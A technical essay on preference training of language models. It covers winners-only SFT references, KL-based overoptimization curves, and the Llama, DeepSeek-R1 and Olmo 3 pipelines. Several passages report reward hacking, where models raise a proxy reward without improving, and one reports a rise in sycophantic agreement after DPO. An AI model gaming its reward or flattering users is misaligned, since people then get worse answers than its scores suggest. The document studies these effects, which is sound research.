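Bias amplification is clearest when a model repeatedly trains on selected samples of its own output. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, this process ends with only the highest-reward outputs. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 that a simulated user had selected.

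When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model eventually produced almost nothing but airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the model's output became steadily more uneven across classes. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

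In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) also let the simulated users' tastes drift toward what the model produced. When users initially liked airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially liked cats, the model moved toward cats. With 90% real images in each round, the classes stayed nearly balanced in both cases.

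These experiments measure repeated counting, but in a much stronger form than in the winners-only recipe, which selects once between two responses and then applies DPO. The recipe is more like these loops when the preference data come from models already shaped by earlier preferences. If the preference model behind Anthropic's best-of-16 dialogues had learned the crowdworkers' biases, those biases could be counted four times, in the filter, the labels, SFT and DPO. Replacing the winners-only reference would remove one of those counts.

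### Using different pairs for each stage

Using different pairs for SFT and DPO confines a mistaken label to one stage, at the cost of less data for each.

For small reward differences, the cost is at least as large as the benefit. Suppose that estimating the reward for some trait from n pairs gives an error with variance v/n. SFT multiplies the error by 1/2 and DPO multiplies it by 1/β. If both stages use all the pairs, the errors are the same and add up, so the variance of the total is

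(1/β + 1/2)² v/n.

If each stage uses a different half, the errors are independent but each has twice the variance:

((1/β)² + (1/2)²) · 2v/n.

At β = 0.1 these come to about 110 v/n for using all the pairs twice and 200 v/n for splitting them in half, so halving the data makes the result much noisier. Even the best split, which gives SFT about 5% of the pairs, is no less noisy than using all of them twice.

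Splitting the data between SFT and DPO makes more sense as a defense against memorization, which this calculation leaves out. Memorized winners can inflate the reference margins, and using separate pairs for DPO avoids this. Those pairs can also serve as held-out data for detecting memorization. The closest experiment, in the Pre-DPO work, doesn't favor splitting, but its reference was trained with DPO rather than with SFT on winners.

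Splitting the data randomly does not remove a systematic bias, because both parts contain it. Using different groups of annotators for the two stages would help only if the groups had different biases. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that some groups do. In that case, the less biased labels should go to DPO, because DPO multiplies the bias by 10 at β = 0.1, while SFT halves it.

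SFT on both responses in every pair achieves more than a split because it ignores the labels, so neither the annotators' mistakes nor their biases can affect the reference. SFT no longer favors the better responses either, but a slightly smaller β in DPO would make up for that. Traits that the preferred and rejected responses share would remain, and a developer who wants to remove them has to filter or rewrite the responses.

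## Whether a winners-only reference hides overoptimization

Researchers usually find where overoptimization starts by plotting quality against the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. If that model is a winners-only reference, the plot leaves out how far SFT had already moved the model.

### Measuring quality against distance

The standard method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracing a whole curve with human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality, or gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models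 against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold reward.

At first the proxy score and the gold reward both rose. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Of 1,000 answers, it was a garbled description of a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high as the sponge's but a gold reward of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 answers was a sensible one about potholes, so the curves average over many prompts.

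Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL(π‖π_init), where π_init is the policy before optimization. Two formulas fit the gold reward, measured as the gain over π_init:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − c d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − c log d)

The constants α and c depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and c sets how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. Gao and colleagues write β for c, but here β is the strength of the KL anchor. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

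Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so the same KL can correspond to different amounts of improvement for different methods. KL was more informative within one method, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same distance.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy scored higher on the proxy reward at a given distance, but its gold reward at that distance did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but Lambert states that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance. If Gao and colleagues are right, the reference matters mainly because it helps determine where the policy stops.

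### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Besides DPO, they tested the related losses IPO, which pushes the policy's margin over the reference toward a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing once that margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

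For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. With a small β, most runs did best within the first 25% of a single pass through the data and then got worse as KL continued to grow. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in √KL fit about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the formula's logarithmic term.

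Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also plotted win rate against how far the probability of held-out winners had fallen since preference training began. This drop is another measure of distance from a reference that fits the winners, and the plot had a hump too. Summaries were better when the winners had lost some probability, but worse when they had lost more. Developers therefore can't ignore a large drop, though not every drop is a warning sign.

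Both kinds of plot measure distance only from the reference. The paper says such references are usually trained with SFT on the preferred responses, but it describes its own SFT stage only as training on the summarization data. It doesn't report the distance from the model that wrote the summaries or from the original Pythia.

### How many nats a dataset can support

Where the gold reward peaks should depend on how much the preference data reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. If a policy is K nats from a base policy and the dataset has M comparisons, its expected gain is at most

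σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy K nats from a base policy that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. So the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses some improvement, and a larger one risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

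For the 170,000 Anthropic dialogues in the original DPO experiment, log M is 12.0 nats, and doubling the dataset would add only 0.69. These numbers are useful for judging how much a change in the data should change the KL budget. They shouldn't serve as a literal limit for DPO, since p is unknown and real training uses KL less efficiently than the theory's ideal selection.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on the labels. The highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M fit much better than √M (R² of 0.992 against 0.803) but only slightly better than log M (0.990). These results are good evidence that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence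 for the budget itself, because the largest best-of-n policy was only 8 nats from its source and no policies were trained.

The theorem also assumes that the base policy is "reward-blind", meaning it may depend on which responses annotators compared but not on the rewards. A winners-only reference breaks this assumption because the labels determined its training data. A reference trained on both responses in every pair satisfies it, as long as no earlier filter selected the responses for quality. With a winners-only reference, the theorem still applies if K is the distance from the source.

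### Moving the starting point

The reinforcement learning formula gives a simple way to see what a moved starting point does. Setting the derivative of R(d) = d(α − c log d) to zero gives

log d* = α/c − 1, or d* = exp(α/c − 1),

and the gold reward at this peak is c d*. Suppose α = 0.522 and c = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at d* = 5, which is 25 nats from the source, and the gain there is 1.0.

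Now suppose that a developer measures the same policy's distance from the reference instead. The result is smaller by

gap = E_π[log(π_ref(y)/π_0(y))],

which is the part of the KL divergence that the penalty leaves out. The policy and its quality haven't changed, but the peak appears somewhere else:

| Reference | Gap at the peak (nats) | KL from the reference (nats) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 0 | 25.0 | 5.00 |
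| Ideal winners-only reference, largest possible gap | 0.69 | 24.3 | 4.93 |
| Real SFT that moved 9 nats toward the policy's responses | 9 | 16.0 | 4.00 |
| Real SFT that moved 16 nats toward them | 16 | 9.0 | 3.00 |
| Real SFT that imitates the source badly | −11 | 36.0 | 6.00 |

In the ideal case, the shift is at most log 2, which is too small to notice on most plots. Doubling the dataset adds the same amount to a log(pM) budget, so a developer who uses that budget but measures from an ideal winners-only reference exceeds it by no more than if they had counted every comparison twice. A gap of 9 nats would be like overestimating the number of comparisons by a factor of about 8,100.

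With a winners-only reference, quality still rises and then falls as optimization continues. If the developer measures quality at every checkpoint, the best checkpoint is the same whichever model KL is measured from. The risk comes from borrowing a KL budget from someone else's experiment. In the example, a developer who allows 25 nats from a reference that is 9 nats from the source stops 34 nats from the source and still gets a gain of 0.99, because the curve is flat near its peak. If the reference is 50 nats from the source, the policy ends up 75 nats away and the gain falls to 0.78.

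A winners-only reference can also distort comparisons between training methods. A run that starts from one will seem to need less KL to reach a given quality than a run that starts from the source, even if both end at the same policy. In the row with a 16-nat gap, the method would look almost three times as efficient as it is.

Gao and colleagues considered another way of moving the starting point, in which developers collect new comparisons from the latest policy and train a new reward model on them. They assumed that α and c stay the same and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. With k equal rounds, the formula gains a term c log k inside the brackets, which moves the peak to k times its original distance. In the example, two rounds would move the peak from 25 to 100 nats and double the gain. A winners-only reference doesn't get this benefit because it moves the starting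 point without collecting new labels.

Adding distances would also give the wrong answer for this reference. With errorless labels, the winners are at most 0.193 nats from the source, or d = 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 from 5 would put the peak at d = 4.56, or 20.8 nats from the reference. That would be a shift of 4.2 nats, but the largest possible shift is 0.69 nats. Distances can add up when each round keeps making the best responses more likely, but one ideal round of SFT on winners can at most double their probability.

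### Measuring the gap after real SFT

The ideal limit doesn't apply to real SFT, so the gap has to come from samples. Measuring it is fairly cheap:

1. Sample responses from the trained policy on held-out prompts, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens.
2. Compute each response's total log-probability under the policy, the reference and the original model.
3. Average log π − log π_ref to get the usual KL from the reference.
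4. Average log π_ref − log π_original on the same responses to get the gap.

The two averages add up to the policy's KL from the original model, and computing them takes one extra scoring pass with that model. Responses vary a lot, so the estimate needs a reasonable sample. If the gap's standard deviation across responses is 10 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of about 0.3 nats, which is enough to detect a 9-nat gap but not to confirm the ideal limit of 0.69 nats.

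The samples must come from the policy. Averaging the same quantity over the winners in the dataset is easier, but it measures how much SFT raised the winners' probability, which could be very different. The gap also changes as the policy learns, so a developer can't measure it once and add that value to the whole curve.

Deciding which model counts as the original is harder. A developer without the source model can always measure distance from the model just before SFT. This distance shows how far the whole procedure has moved the model. But if the pre-SFT model had never acted as an assistant, most of the distance may come from learning the format and tone of the responses. Measuring from a substitute trained on both responses in every pair would give a result closer to the distance from the source, provided that the substitute imitates the source well.

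A larger gap isn't necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small but well-targeted change can have large effects. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding a KL penalty during SFT kept the model closer to its base but did not improve performance over ordinary SFT, while the paper's own method moved the model further and did better. If winners-only SFT adds 9 nats by teaching a model to answer in complete paragraphs, those nats may have little to do with overoptimization, and the peak could be further from the source than the formula suggests.

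Image generation researchers have already tried monitoring the reference itself. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) updates the reference during training but limits its divergence from the initial pretrained model. Without that limit, the reference could lose its ability to produce good images. When this happened, it no longer regularized the policy properly, and the policy deteriorated too.

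### Why such a reference might reduce overoptimization

SFT on winners plausibly makes overoptimization less likely, because it brings the model closer to the labeled responses before DPO starts.

DPO's own regularization should also work better early in training if the reference already writes responses like those in the dataset. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expanded the DPO loss around the point where the policy equals the reference and found a term that penalizes the squared change in the policy's margin. The gradient of this term matches that of a KL penalty if the training responses come from the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the match holds approximately while the policy still writes responses like those in the data, and it fails as the policy moves away from them.

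SFT on both responses in each pair would have the same benefit, and a small amount of SFT may be enough. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of a general conversation dataset before preference training. With 5–10% of the SFT data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. If the same is true of SFT on winners, a developer could get most of the benefit with less memorization and probably a smaller gap.

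Training on winners specifically gives a small advantage. With error-free labels, ideal SFT on winners is best-of-2 sampling, which improves quality a lot relative to its very small KL of 0.193 nats. If gold rewards are normally distributed, the winners average 0.56 standard deviations better than the source's responses. Aouad and colleagues' bound for that KL is 0.62 standard deviations. Real labels are noisier and real SFT is less exact, so the true gain would be smaller. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the corresponding danger in repeated DPO, where a policy affected by noisy preferences becomes the next reference and carries its errors into the next objective.

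Theory offers some support for training on winners to reduce overoptimization. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) lists DPO with an added SFT loss on the winners among the methods that aim to do this and have finite-sample guarantees. Those guarantees don't carry over directly to a winners-only reference, because the SFT loss applies throughout preference training, while the reference is fixed before it begins.

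Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries labeled by a gold reward model, using a reference trained on a separate SFT dataset rather than on the winners. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, and adding an SFT loss on the winners did not prevent the decline. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs that the policy has become unlikely to generate, avoided the decline and stopped at a KL of about 30 nats (√KL of about 5.5). So overoptimization can occur without a winners-only reference, and adding a loss that favors the winners doesn't reliably prevent it.

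A toy experiment by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues gives similar evidence. They trained a small network to imitate three short sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all tended to move a large share of the probability to sequences outside the pair. The starting model had learned both the winner and the loser, so including losers in SFT doesn't stop this drift when there are very few comparisons.

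### Experiments that keep the original starting point

The best evidence that moving the reference can help comes from TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues at several values of β. They measured KL from the initial SFT model even after the reference had moved. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. At low KL, TR-DPO and ordinary DPO scored about the same. At higher KL, ordinary DPO's ratings began to fall, while TR-DPO kept a higher average rating at the same KL.

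A reference that moves away from its starting point therefore doesn't necessarily make overoptimization worse. But TR-DPO's moving reference has also learned from the losers, and the SFT model from which KL was measured was trained on winners. TR-DPO also may not achieve the best performance for a given amount of KL. On the same dialogue data, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a better trade-off between KL and performance for its own method.

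Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, come closest to showing what is hidden when KL is measured from a starting point that moves. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with new preference labels from a gold reward model in each round. Depending on the run, each new round started from the original SFT model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of that policy and the one it had started from. The plots show gold reward against KL from the original SFT model, so later rounds that didn't restart from that model visibly begin far from zero. If KL had been measured from each round's own starting point, every round would have seemed to begin at zero.

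Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and could not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Blending did better but couldn't rescue runs that had badly overoptimized. These policies began a round already damaged, and a plot that started from zero each time would have left out the earlier optimization that damaged them. This setting is much harsher than one round of SFT on winners, though. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, and an ideal winners-only reference can account for at most 0.69 of those.

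No published experiment with a winners-only reference seems to have plotted quality against both distance from the reference and distance from the source. A setup like Gao and colleagues' would make this easy because the source is known. Researchers could run DPO from the source and from a winners-only reference, then plot the quality of both sets of policies against their distance from the source. If SFT on the winners merely moves the starting point, the two curves should nearly coincide. A higher curve for the winners-only runs would mean the SFT stage protects against overoptimization, and a lower one would mean it had already used up some of the improvement the labels could support.

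## What published training pipelines do

Developers who publish their training methods rarely follow the winners-only recipe exactly. Meta and DeepSeek, for example, sampled responses from their own models, so they already had the source policy that the recipe tries to approximate. They still trained on selected responses before or between rounds of preference training, and their selection was often much stricter than picking the better of two responses.

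### Choosing the best of many samples

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. Beirami and colleagues proved an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on how far choosing the best of n responses can move a model, and this bound is much higher for 10 to 30 responses than for two. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed rewards.

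| Samples per prompt | Largest KL from the source (nats) | Largest rise in a response's probability | Average gain in reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2 times | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 times | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 times | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 30 times | 2.04 |

If such a model becomes the reference, the penalty can leave out up to log n of the KL divergence, where n is the number of samples the best one was chosen from. This is 2.3 nats for 10 samples and 3.4 for 30, compared with 0.69 for the winners of pairs. Selection still raises the reward less than DPO does. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, best-of-10 selection raises the average reward about as much as KL-regularized training with β = 0.65, and Meta then ran DPO with a weaker penalty, β = 0.1.

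A reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its choices lack the random noise that weakens selection by human annotators. But training on those choices moves the policy toward the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out helpfulness pairs. Agreement was 81% when annotators had called one response significantly better, and 55% when they saw almost no difference.

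Other developers keep every response that passes a test. If a share s of the samples passes, the selected responses are at most log(1/s) nats from the source. This limit is 0.69 nats if half the samples pass and 2.3 nats if one in ten passes, so a hard test can select as strongly as best-of-30 sampling.

### OpenAI's top-rated samples

OpenAI used this kind of filter for some of its early instruction-following models. It fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. For the next model, text-davinci-003, it switched to PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*.

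OpenAI used training on top-rated samples and PPO in successive models, as two ways of using human judgments, but it is unclear whether they were two stages of one pipeline. In OpenAI's published RLHF procedure, PPO started from a model trained on demonstrations, so it is uncertain whether a model trained on top-rated samples served as the reference for text-davinci-003.

### Llama 2: selection, then PPO

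Llama 2 is a clearer case of selection followed by preference training. Meta first fine-tuned the model on 27,540 demonstrations. Annotators then eventually made over a million comparisons between pairs of responses from different versions of the model, and Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, Meta sampled several responses from the latest model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned on the responses it had kept.

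The first four RLHF versions used only this method. After that, Meta ran PPO on top of the fine-tuned checkpoint, with rewards from models trained on the same kind of comparisons. Preferences therefore influenced training twice, first in the choice of examples and then in PPO.

Meta's KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from what Meta calls "the original policy". PPO continued from the checkpoint trained on selected samples, so that checkpoint was probably the reference, although Meta's description is ambiguous. PPO ran for only 200 to 400 iterations, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. With so few iterations, the final policy depends more on the starting checkpoint.

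Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the selected samples. Meta trained the smaller models on the larger one's best responses, so at this stage they largely learned to imitate a stronger model.

Selection caused at least one visible problem. Meta's third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta then added the best samples from all previous versions and reported considerable improvement, but gave no figures. A reward model for general helpfulness may give little weight to rhyme, so a model can lose the skill through repeated selection without its score falling much.

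Meta also looked for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better. It compared its own reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data and saw no divergence, and it suggested that the repeated updates might have helped. Throughout, it collected new comparisons from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate when the responses change.

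Meta's safety data also contained many unsafe winners. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, and only the winner was safe in another 18%. Therefore, 35% of the winners were unsafe, compared with 44% of all responses.

### Llama 3: selection, then DPO

Meta repeated its Llama 3 procedure six times. In each round, it trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, used that model to select samples for SFT, and then ran DPO on the most recent comparisons. The newest preferences thus influenced SFT indirectly, through the reward model, and DPO directly. This resembles the winners-only recipe, which also uses preferences twice, except that Meta ran SFT on newly sampled responses instead of the winners themselves.

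The DPO stage started from the SFT model. Standard DPO also uses that model as the frozen reference, so the reference would already have been trained on responses the reward model selected.

Meta's DPO training included an SFT loss on the preferred responses, with a coefficient of 0.2, partly to stop their log-probability from falling. This made the preferred responses SFT targets during preference training rather than before it. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. With these tokens included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta thinks this happened because the same tokens appeared in both preferred and rejected responses.

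Early rounds produced too many emojis and exclamation points, and an overly apologetic tone. Meta used rules to remove or change such examples and rebalanced how often phrases like "I'm sorry" appeared. This pipeline used repeated selection and needed active style correction, but selection didn't necessarily cause the problem, since the original samples may have had the same flaws.

Selecting by quality can also change which prompts remain. For programming examples, Meta at first kept only those with perfect scores for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter removed many of the hardest prompts, so Meta revised some of the answers to hard prompts until they passed. Taking the winner of every pair avoids this particular problem because every prompt keeps one response.

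Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on its own programming answers also did not improve it, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta added checks such as running the code. Smaller models did improve when trained on the larger model's answers. This fits the earlier evidence that the benefit of SFT depends heavily on where the examples come from.

Both Llama reports are good evidence that a developer can train on selected responses, optimize a related preference signal and get a useful model. Neither compares the full procedure with one that skips the selection stage, so they can't show how much selection contributed or whether it made later overoptimization worse.

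### How the anchor moves from round to round

Repeated selection moves a model much further than the KL divergence within any one round suggests. Suppose a share F of the source's responses score below some response y. The best of n samples scores below y only if all n do, which has probability Fⁿ. If a model matches the distribution of these best-of-n responses exactly and the developer repeats the process, the probability becomes F^(n²) after two rounds and F^(nᵗ) after t rounds. Choosing the best of n for t rounds is therefore the same as choosing the best of nᵗ samples once.

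Six rounds of best-of-10 would amount to choosing the best of a million samples from the original model. The final model could be 12.8 nats from the original, even though each round moved it at most 1.40 nats from the previous model and those six distances add up to only 8.4 nats. Six rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-64, which is at most 3.2 nats from the original.

The calculation assumes a fixed reward model, perfect SFT and no other training. Meta changed the reward model between rounds and mixed in other data, so its models may not have moved this far in any single direction. But the example shows why we can learn little about the whole process from a KL divergence measured from the latest reference.

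For Llama 2, Meta started each new RLHF version from the base model. This prevents memorization in one version's weights from passing directly to the next. But the new training samples come from the latest model, so the effects of selection persist and restarting doesn't restore the original reference policy.

### DeepSeek-R1: SFT between two stages of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of edited reasoning examples, then ran reinforcement learning with automatic checks for correct answers. It sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, removing any whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 responses, to which it added about 200,000 examples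 of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

DeepSeek ran SFT on this collection and then a second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the SFT started again from the base model rather than from the checkpoint that had produced the samples. The second stage therefore started from a model trained largely on another model's successful samples.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reported scores at each stage:

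| Benchmark | After the first RL stage | After SFT on selected and other data | After the second RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The model trained from scratch on filtered samples kept the mathematical ability of the model that generated them, so SFT can pass on much of what a model learned through reinforcement learning. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Guo and colleagues attribute the SFT-stage gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the added general and software-engineering data.

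DeepSeek selected the reasoning samples for correctness and also rewarded correctness in both stages of reinforcement learning. Reusing correctness is probably less risky than counting a human preference several times, since a correct answer stays correct however often training rewards it. The correctness checks can still have loopholes, but DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking.

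DeepSeek used a learned preference reward for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on this reward could lead to reward hacking. To reduce length bias, it also kept the preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data similar in length.

DeepSeek also moved the reference during reinforcement learning. It replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a policy trained for thousands of steps can end up far from where it started. R1-Zero, an earlier model without SFT, was trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 25 times. The KL penalty limited how fast the policy could move but not its total distance from the starting policy.

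If the second stage for R1 kept this schedule, the reference changed at step 1,600, after 300 steps of training on the preference reward. For the last 100 steps, the new reference would already have included much of the preference training it was meant to restrain. A low KL divergence from that reference would not have been evidence against reward hacking, which may be one reason to limit the number of steps directly.

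Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the R1 recipe. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents that also went through SFT between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled four reasoning attempts per question, filtered them, and retrained a clean checkpoint on about a million examples. They favored questions on which the retained attempts agreed, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

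### Olmo 3: a reference trained on other data

The Allen Institute for AI keeps SFT and preference data more separate in its recent open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the order for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a different order for Apertus 1.5 8B, with reinforcement learning before DPO, so a standard DPO reference there would be a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

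For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, many of them filtered for correctness. The later DPO stage used the Qwen 3 pairs, in which the developers treated the larger model's response as the preferred one.

*Olmo 3* (2025) includes a rare direct test of adding SFT on the winners. The developers took a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and either trained it further on the winners alone or ran DPO on the pairs:

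| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the winners | 83.2 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Olmo SFT model | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the winners | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT on the preferred responses lowered every benchmark score. In the experiment by Pan, Cai and colleagues, by contrast, SFT on the best responses achieved most of DPO's improvement. The Olmo developers suggest that the preferred responses were worse than the examples their model had already learned from. That is plausible, but Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, scored higher than the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks, so a stronger model's responses aren't necessarily useful for SFT. The mix of prompts or the training settings could also have contributed.

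This is evidence against training an already good SFT model on the preferred responses before DPO. It isn't conclusive, because the developers didn't run DPO from the model with the extra SFT. DPO might have recovered the lost benchmark performance, and a model that scores worse on benchmarks might still have been a good reference.

For the conversational version, the developers combined Qwen pairs with pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Their first judged pairs failed to improve on older data, apparently because both responses were usually good. They fixed this by including responses from weaker models and always using the worst response as the loser. Like the theory, this suggests that a model can learn from a DPO pair even when the winner is no longer worth imitating.

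In both kinds of pairs, the preferred response tended to be longer. It was more than 500 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs, so the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational data. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval scores rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or fell, so the developers chose the amount of data by testing the resulting models instead of setting a KL budget.

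One team removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and reported that this did not cause overoptimization. When they trained only on following precise instructions, the model got worse at general conversation, but they avoided this by mixing several kinds of tasks. Varied rewards can apparently prevent some of the degradation that developers once expected the KL penalty to prevent.

DPO did amplify one unwanted trait, sycophantic agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of such agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The increase was larger with the Qwen pairs alone than with the judged pairs alone. Since Olmo's SFT stage did not use the winners of these pairs, a winners-only reference can't explain the increase. Annotators' taste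 for flattery can't explain the effect of the Qwen pairs either, because no annotator chose the winners.
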